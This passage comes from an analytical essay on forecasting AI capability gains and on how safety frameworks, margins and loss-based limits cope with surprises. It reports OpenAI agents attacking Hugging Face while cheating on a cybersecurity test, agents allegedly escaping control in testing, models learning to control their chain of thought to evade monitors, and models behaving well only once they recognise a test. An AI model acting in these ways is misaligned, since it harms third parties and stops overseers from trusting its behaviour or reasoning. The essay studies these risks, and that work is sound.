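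This would also explain why Anthropic's curve bends less, since a company that had kept improving its base models would have had less catching up to do.

Delay can also make the gains from separate improvements appear all at once, because some methods, like the Transformer, help more at larger scale. Researchers who collected several such methods during two years of small experiments would see modest gains in those experiments, then a large combined gain in the first big run.

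A new method could also explain the drop in OpenAI's loss, since large gains in efficiency were evidently available. In September 2026 Magic, a small company, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its recipe used less than a tenth of the computing power of the leading open-weight base models. It matched one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about a fiftieth of the operations, for roughly half a million dollars. With an exponent of 0.05, a tenfold gain in efficiency lowers loss by about 11 percent. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.12 between February and November, or 13 percent of GPT-4's loss, so a gain like Magic's would be nearly enough to explain the drop. But Magic describes its gain as the result of compounding over a long time, which sounds more like many improvements than one big one. OpenAI hasn't said which methods it used.

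Finally, AI systems may have helped to find the improvements, but the timing makes this an unlikely cause of the break. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help in March 2026, and 46 percent in October. A base model released in early 2026 must have grown out of research from 2025, when the agents were presumably weaker still. AI could have contributed much more to the models that followed. Lorica notes that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a possible burst of AI-assisted breakthroughs in training methods in 2027 at the earliest, which suggests that he doesn't see the 2026 fall as that burst.

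People who concluded that pretraining was plateauing were wrong. They had good reason to think so, since OpenAI's pretraining loss had barely moved in almost three years, but they mistook one company's delay for a limit of the method. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures as some of the first evidence on the question from a closed laboratory.

### Did each laboratory speed up once?

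The case for AI-assisted research is stronger at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually full access to the company's internal data. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its main conclusion is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for this attribution.

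Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to be helping. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts. In her model, a company's effective computing power is its actual computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, so their growth rates add up:

g = c + m

Here g is the growth rate of effective computing power, c that of actual computing power and m that of efficiency. If c stays the same and g doubles, m has to rise to 2m + c, which is an increase by a factor of

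2 + c/m

This factor is 3 if computing power and efficiency contribute equally, and 2.5 if computing power contributes half as much as efficiency. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of their product, so tripling that rate with the same computing power takes nine times as much research labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times. She raises this to roughly 10 because the easiest improvements are found first, and notes that Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

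Those numbers are demanding, which is a reason both to take the assessment seriously and to look at other explanations. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, nostalgebraist argues that people have mistaken a single kind of speed-up for two. ECI scores for the best models rose about twice as fast from 2024, but the acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not speed up at that time, and their pace doubled only in late 2025.

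Suppose OpenAI improves by 10 points a year and then by 20 from 2024, while Anthropic improves by 12 and then by 24 from late 2025. OpenAI leads after its speed-up until Anthropic overtakes it. The leader's pace rises from about 10 or 12 points a year to 20 and then 24, so it doubles over the two speed-ups rather than quadrupling. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because agents weren't good enough then. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's similar speed-up shouldn't have a similar cause, namely large-scale reinforcement learning, which arrived later at Anthropic.

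This is a good challenge to the claim that AI assistance started the acceleration, but a weaker one to the claim that it now sustains it, which is closer to what METR concluded. The delay also needs explaining, since Anthropic was already releasing reasoning models in early 2025. nostalgebraist's account would work only if Anthropic adopted the method well before applying it at full scale.

Anthropic's data can also be read in other ways. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data fit quite well with a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The choice of index matters too. Anthropic uses its own version of ECI, and Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's version, which depends more on mathematics at the top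 end.

### Forecasts that people got wrong

Trend lines are only one kind of forecast. People also put dates and probabilities on particular achievements, and some of those predictions missed badly.

In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The best model at the time scored 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and a little over 50 percent by 2025. In June 2022 a Google model called Minerva scored 50.3 percent, three years earlier than forecast.

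Google's results show where the extra points came from. Minerva was a version of PaLM, a much larger model than any the forecasters had seen tested on MATH. But PaLM scored only 8.8 percent, even with worked solutions in its prompt, so extra size alone would have left the score below the forecast. Training PaLM further on mathematical and scientific text raised the score to 33.6 percent. The team added the remaining 17 points, roughly, by having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer.

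Further training and repeated sampling are forms of elicitation in the broad sense. The Google team applied both deliberately to a problem it wanted to solve. The forecasters seem to have extrapolated from the slow progress of models that nobody had yet seriously tried to make good at mathematics.

Longer-range forecasts of AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a top contest for school students, were also too low. In a debate about how abruptly AI would progress, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an AI less than an 8 percent chance of winning gold by the end of 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 percent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong forecasting records put the chance at 2.3 percent and specialists put it at 8.6 percent. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each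 solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

A single unlikely event doesn't prove a forecast wrong, since things with an 8 percent chance do happen. But 2.3 percent was clearly too low, and there was already a sign of this in 2024, when a pair of DeepMind systems missed gold by one point. Those systems worked largely in a formal language that a computer can check, and some of their solutions took days. The 2025 models wrote ordinary mathematical prose within the contest's time limit.

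The advance between those two years came from reinforcement learning and from giving models more computation to reason with, the same changes that accompanied the general speed-up. Both were planned research, and companies were spending far more on them. A forecaster in 2022 could have known that this research and investment were likely, but would have found it hard to tell whether they would be enough in three years or in ten.

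In 2026, forecasters underestimated the pace of AI research. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. The new estimate was about 2. It also put events several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers had considered extreme. Cotra also thinks the result suggests much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

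These forecasts may have been less wrong than they look, because the bottom of METR's range, 1.3, is the top of Greenblatt's. Neither nostalgebraist's nor METR's explanation of the error involves an unforeseen discovery. If nostalgebraist is right, the forecasts may have been right about how much AI was helping but wrong about when Anthropic would scale up reinforcement learning. On METR's account, they underestimated how useful existing kinds of agents would become to researchers as the agents improved.

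Progress was faster than any of these people expected, but the list includes only misses that others thought worth discussing. It omits successes such as OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss, so it can't be used to estimate how often forecasts fail.

### Accident or timing?

None of the three breaks in trend or these missed forecasts is known to have begun with an accidental discovery. The closest link is chain of thought, which GPT-3 users found partly by accident in 2020 and which reasoning models later built on. It had been public for a year when Steinhardt's forecasters made their predictions, and for four years when o1 came out. Later work on training models to reason well changed the trend, and a forecaster who had read the users' posts in 2020 would have had little idea how long that work would take.

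An accidental discovery is hardest to rule out for the loss figures. Someone at OpenAI may have found one of the improvements in its 2026 models by accident, and outsiders couldn't know. But if gw is right, the fall in loss came from combining two years of improvements with a delayed increase in scale, so it wouldn't have depended on any one of them.

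## How should safety plans allow for abilities nobody predicted?

Many developers now publish plans for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, and every such plan relies on some forecast of how fast models will improve. The forecasters who expected AI to need three more years for competition mathematics lost little by being wrong, but a developer that misjudges progress by a few months could end up with a model that can do more harm than its safeguards can prevent.

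### Thresholds, tests and margins

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described how safety plans usually work. A developer decides in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with only basic technical training make biological weapons, and then tests its models for them. In one kind of test, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with or without a model's help, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates. The results inform decisions about developing and releasing the model.

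Tests happen at intervals and safeguards take time to build, so a plan also needs a warning line below the dangerous threshold, with a margin between the two. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and set the warning line a factor of six below the threshold. A model just under the line at one test could then use four times as much effective computing power by the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold.

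The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the third within ten weeks. Anthropic also publishes reports arguing, claim by claim, that the risk from its models is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

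Such an argument can draw on more evidence than a pass mark, but it is harder for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including the company's research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Governments have added rules, which Miles Kodama, Michael Chen and Garrett Xu summarise for laboratory staff in METR's *Notes* (2026). The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest on forecasting. Developers that sign it estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built, and explain their assumptions. They also agree to keep a safety margin that allows for improvements to a model after testing and for tests that understate its abilities.

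The American state laws focus more on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

### How wide should the margin be?

If an ability doubles every d months and tests are t months apart, it grows between tests by a factor of 2^(t/d). A discovery might also multiply it by some factor J all at once. To be sure of catching a model before it reaches the threshold, a developer needs

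margin = J × 2^(t/d)

Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 100 hours. Real thresholds describe dangerous abilities, but a time horizon makes the arithmetic easy. With tests six months apart, the warning line has to be this low:

| Doubling time | Growth between tests | Warning line | Warning line with a twofold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8× | 55 hours | 28 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.2× | 31 hours | 16 hours |

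A developer that trusted the old seven-month trend would put its warning line at 55 hours, and a model with a horizon of 54 hours would pass. If horizons were really doubling every 3.6 months, the developer's models would reach the 100-hour threshold after about three months and 171 hours by the next test. For almost three months, the developer would have models over the threshold without the safeguards it had promised. This mistake is realistic because growth in time horizons did speed up in this way.

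The developer also needs time to build the safeguards. If that takes three months after a model crosses the warning line, t is effectively nine months, and at the faster pace the margin has to be 5.7-fold even without a jump.

More frequent tests help with a faster trend. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, testing about every three months brings growth between tests back down to 1.8-fold. But more frequent tests don't reduce the jump J. If somebody finds a better way to prompt a model the day after a test, the jump is the same size whether the next test is in one month or six. Past trends also don't set an upper limit on J, so the twofold jump in the table is only an example.

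A very wide margin can trigger safeguards too early. In November 2026, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, so a warning line at 16 hours would already have required safeguards against an ability that was still some distance away. If this happens often enough, people may stop taking warnings seriously.

### A warning line that Anthropic may have crossed

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In August 2026 the company reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, which had access to private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed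 Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These findings are compatible, because the warning line includes a margin and a developer should cross it while the risk is still low. But the warning only helps if people can agree that the line has been crossed. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be working without AI. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, points out that the company's best task-based tests of research ability had also saturated. Once models get nearly everything right, a test can't show how far they are from a higher threshold.

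In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed a threshold. Developers can have good reasons to revise a threshold, especially one written before anybody knew how to measure the ability. But if a developer can move the threshold after reaching it, the safety margin protects against much less than its calculated size suggests.

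The safeguards can fail too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also notes that Anthropic had disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous content. The gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and even a perfect forecast of the model's abilities would not have revealed it.

### What people add after release

A test measures what a model can do with the prompts and tools available at the time. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to estimate how much later improvements add. They looked at better prompts, access to tools, programs that let a model work in several steps, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on new data. To compare these, they estimated how much extra training compute would have raised a model's score by the same amount.

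Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. They were also cheap, with fine-tuning typically costing less than 1 percent as much as the original training, so many people besides the developer could afford it.

A gain of that size would use up most of the margin in Anthropic's first policy. After fourfold growth between tests, a model could have only a factor of 1.5 left. A fivefold gain would then put it at more than three times the threshold. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, though, and relied on published results, which tend to show a technique on the tasks where it helps most. Such gains can also overlap, like the improvements to training methods that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

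Newer figures suggest that later training now brings larger gains, though not always at lower cost. In Lorica's comparison, o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o with roughly the same pretraining loss, but much of the gain came from reinforcement learning on a scale that few outsiders could afford. Users of a closed model couldn't have done this training because it requires access to the weights.

Small changes can still matter for safety. Researchers at METR fine-tuned four reasoning models on small sets of examples with instructions about what to write in their chains of thought. On tasks unlike those examples, the models followed such instructions 8.8 percent of the time on average, up from 2.9 percent, according to METR's *Notes*. That is still low, but many developers look for bad intentions by reading a model's chain of thought, and this becomes less reliable if the model can control what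 it writes there.

Test scores can also overstate ability. METR also found that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular programming test. A plan that adds a margin for hidden ability to an inflated score may therefore exaggerate the danger. Developers need to know which way each test tends to err before they decide how much margin to add.

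### Matching the remedy to the surprise

Widening the safety margin doesn't help with an ability that nobody measures. Other remedies can help, but each suits a different kind of surprise.

| Remedy | Best at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger elicitation before release | Abilities that ordinary tests understate | Techniques that nobody has invented yet |
| Retesting after release | Gains from new prompts, tools and fine-tuning | Behaviour outside the test set |
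| Open-ended searches | Behaviour that nobody has thought to name | Rare behaviour, and behaviour that models hide in tests |
| Staged access | Rare failures and unexpected uses | Dangers that arise before release |
| Incident reports | Failures of models or safeguards in real use | The first case of a new kind |

Stronger elicitation might have revealed GPT-3's hidden arithmetic ability before release. Retesting after release would have revealed it if the testers had kept up with what users had discovered, since repeating the original test with the original prompts would have shown nothing new.

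Tests of coding alone would have missed emergent misalignment, so finding it takes an open-ended search. The European code includes open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. But models increasingly recognise tests. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability, and found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart. According to METR's *Notes*, models often do this by noticing that an environment looks fake or that a task is a trap. A model may then behave well only because it has recognised the trap.

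Staged access means letting a small group use a model before everyone else. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 requests. A test with 1,000 requests has a 1 percent chance of revealing it. If 1,000 early users make 100 requests each, the chance is 63 percent, and only about one person is likely to encounter the failure. If a million people used the model at that rate from the start, there would be about 1,000 cases. But an early user has to recognise the failure as important and report it, which again takes what Walpole called sagacity.

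A company's own staff usually get access to a new model first. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes an unreleased model, stronger than Claude Mythos 5, that Anthropic's staff were already using heavily in August. If a safety plan's safeguards start only at public release, they would come too late for any danger from that use.

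After a first accident, an incident report can prevent a second one at another company. Reporting laws also partly correct the survivorship bias in the history of discoveries, because they cover events that nobody would choose to publish. But somebody has to notice an incident before it can be reported. Anthropic could not have reported its classifier gap within 15 days of its start, because the gap went unnoticed for eleven months.

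### Was the Hugging Face attack foreseeable?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Alexander Barry, a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that their ability to do this should not have been too surprising. His reason, as summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), is that several earlier evaluations, including some by the UK AI Security Institute, had shown that models could find and exploit weaknesses in realistic systems.

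Barry seems to be right about the ability to hack, since a capability threshold combined with good tests could have given a warning. But those tests covered only hacking that people had asked for, so they did not show that agents would attack a real company without being told to.

A reader commenting on Barry's argument thought this was foreseeable too, because experts had long warned that models trained by reinforcement learning would exploit loopholes in their goals. The general kind of behaviour was foreseeable, but the warnings were much less useful for predicting when it would happen, who the target would be, or whether OpenAI's barriers would hold.

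The expected number of such incidents is roughly

runs × chance of trying × chance of succeeding × chance that the barriers fail

Suppose a company does 10,000 runs, agents try something forbidden in one run in 1,000, and the barriers fail one time in ten. If the agents are skilled enough to succeed only 1 percent of the time, the company should expect 0.01 incidents. If their success rate rises to 50 percent and nothing else changes, it should expect 0.5. A bad tendency and a weak barrier can therefore go unnoticed for a long time and then cause incidents as ability improves, even if the improvement was predictable. The real agents did not act independently, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

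On this view, the company could have learned most from earlier attempts that failed. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that it lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If that is true and some of those cases came before July, the company had direct evidence about the tendency and the barriers, which no forecast of hacking ability could have provided.

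Some protections don't require anyone to predict an ability. A monitor that checks each action and blocks forbidden ones can stop an agent from leaving its test environment, whatever skill the agent uses. METR has built a basic monitor of this kind and published the claims that would have to be true for it to work, along with the gaps in the evidence for them.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits based on loss

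Every framework described so far starts from a list of dangerous abilities. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed a limit that doesn't need such a list. He argues that surprising capabilities mainly come from better prediction of text, so developers should agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not pass the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

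Pachocki gives his reason in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He writes of the transformative capabilities he expects next that "we may not be testing for them today". He also expects today's methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as models improve. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards before each further step.

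A loss limit has an advantage over a limit on computing power. If somebody accidentally discovers a much more efficient way to train, a model could become far stronger without using more computation, but its loss would still show the improvement. A METR employee quoted by thezvi, speaking in a personal capacity, similarly says that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

The limit would not catch a discovery like chain of thought, which doesn't show up in the loss. Kaplan welcomed the proposal, but this is one of his main objections. If developers can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". The difference between GPT-4o and o3 shows how much reinforcement learning can improve a model. He also objects that the companies' loss figures can't be compared, and suggests independent testers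 and evaluators who work inside the companies.

Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic would reach the same per-token limit much sooner. An independent body could probably fix this by measuring every company's models on one secret text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

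Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think a third party could easily provide a shared test. The three, who work at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, support the proposal but prefer other ways of slowing down. One of their worries is cheating. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite loss, because it gives some tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable.

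That trick would be obvious, but a subtler one could be enough. A developer could make a model with a loss of 0.70 score a safe-looking 0.76 by making it worse at predicting tokens that make up just 1 percent of the test text. If the model gives each of those tokens about 1/400 of its previous probability, the loss on them rises by 6 and the average loss by 0.06. To catch this, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether the loss quickly falls. Larsen and colleagues note that it may also be unclear what counts as cheating, for instance if a company starts training models to predict several tokens at once.

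Their other main worry is overhang, progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. Suppose a limit lasts a year, during which training methods become three times as efficient and computing budgets grow 4.1-fold. The first model after the limit could have 12 times the effective computing power of the last one before it. With an exponent of 0.05, its loss would be about 12 percent lower, all in one step. This jump is the J in the margin formula, and the safety measure itself would have caused it. If gw's account of OpenAI's delayed pretraining is right, something similar has already happened without any limit.

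Larsen and colleagues don't think this makes the limit a bad idea. It would do net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighed the time gained, and the limit might stay in place or be lifted gradually. They would also like developers to restrict research on better training methods. That would reduce the overhang, but compliance would be much harder to check than a model's loss, especially since a useful method can turn up in a small experiment meant to test something else.

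### Margins, or limits by default?

People who want to plan from trends have a fair case, because overall capability has followed usable trends for years and even the recent breaks changed the pace only by a factor of about two. A developer can allow for a change of that size by planning around the fastest recent pace, testing more often and leaving a margin for a jump. It can then release useful models without first answering every question about what they might do.

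The opposing case is that a good forecast of overall capability does little to predict which dangerous ability comes next, and the worst surprises may be unlike anything on record. A safety margin based on the history of chemical explosives would not have covered nuclear weapons. If a mistake could be irreversible, it makes sense to require evidence of safety before going further. Larsen and colleagues want AI development to slow down now because they think alignment, security and society's preparations are inadequate for what they forecast, not because they distrust forecasts.

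Limits and pauses also depend on forecasting. Somebody has to choose the loss at which a limit applies, and Pachocki chose his range by extrapolating from recent progress. The disagreement is over whether development should continue when the evidence is unclear. Most frameworks allow it to continue unless a test gives a reason to stop, whereas a limit requires the developer to justify continuing.

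For an ability that people can name and measure, such as hacking, a margin based on the faster trend seems adequate if outsiders can check it and the developer can't change the threshold. For abilities that nobody has named, there is nothing to measure, so stopping by default makes more sense. But a company that stops alone puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". A company in that position has a strong incentive to restart before it knows enough, which is an argument for agreeing with its rivals in advance on what would justify restarting.
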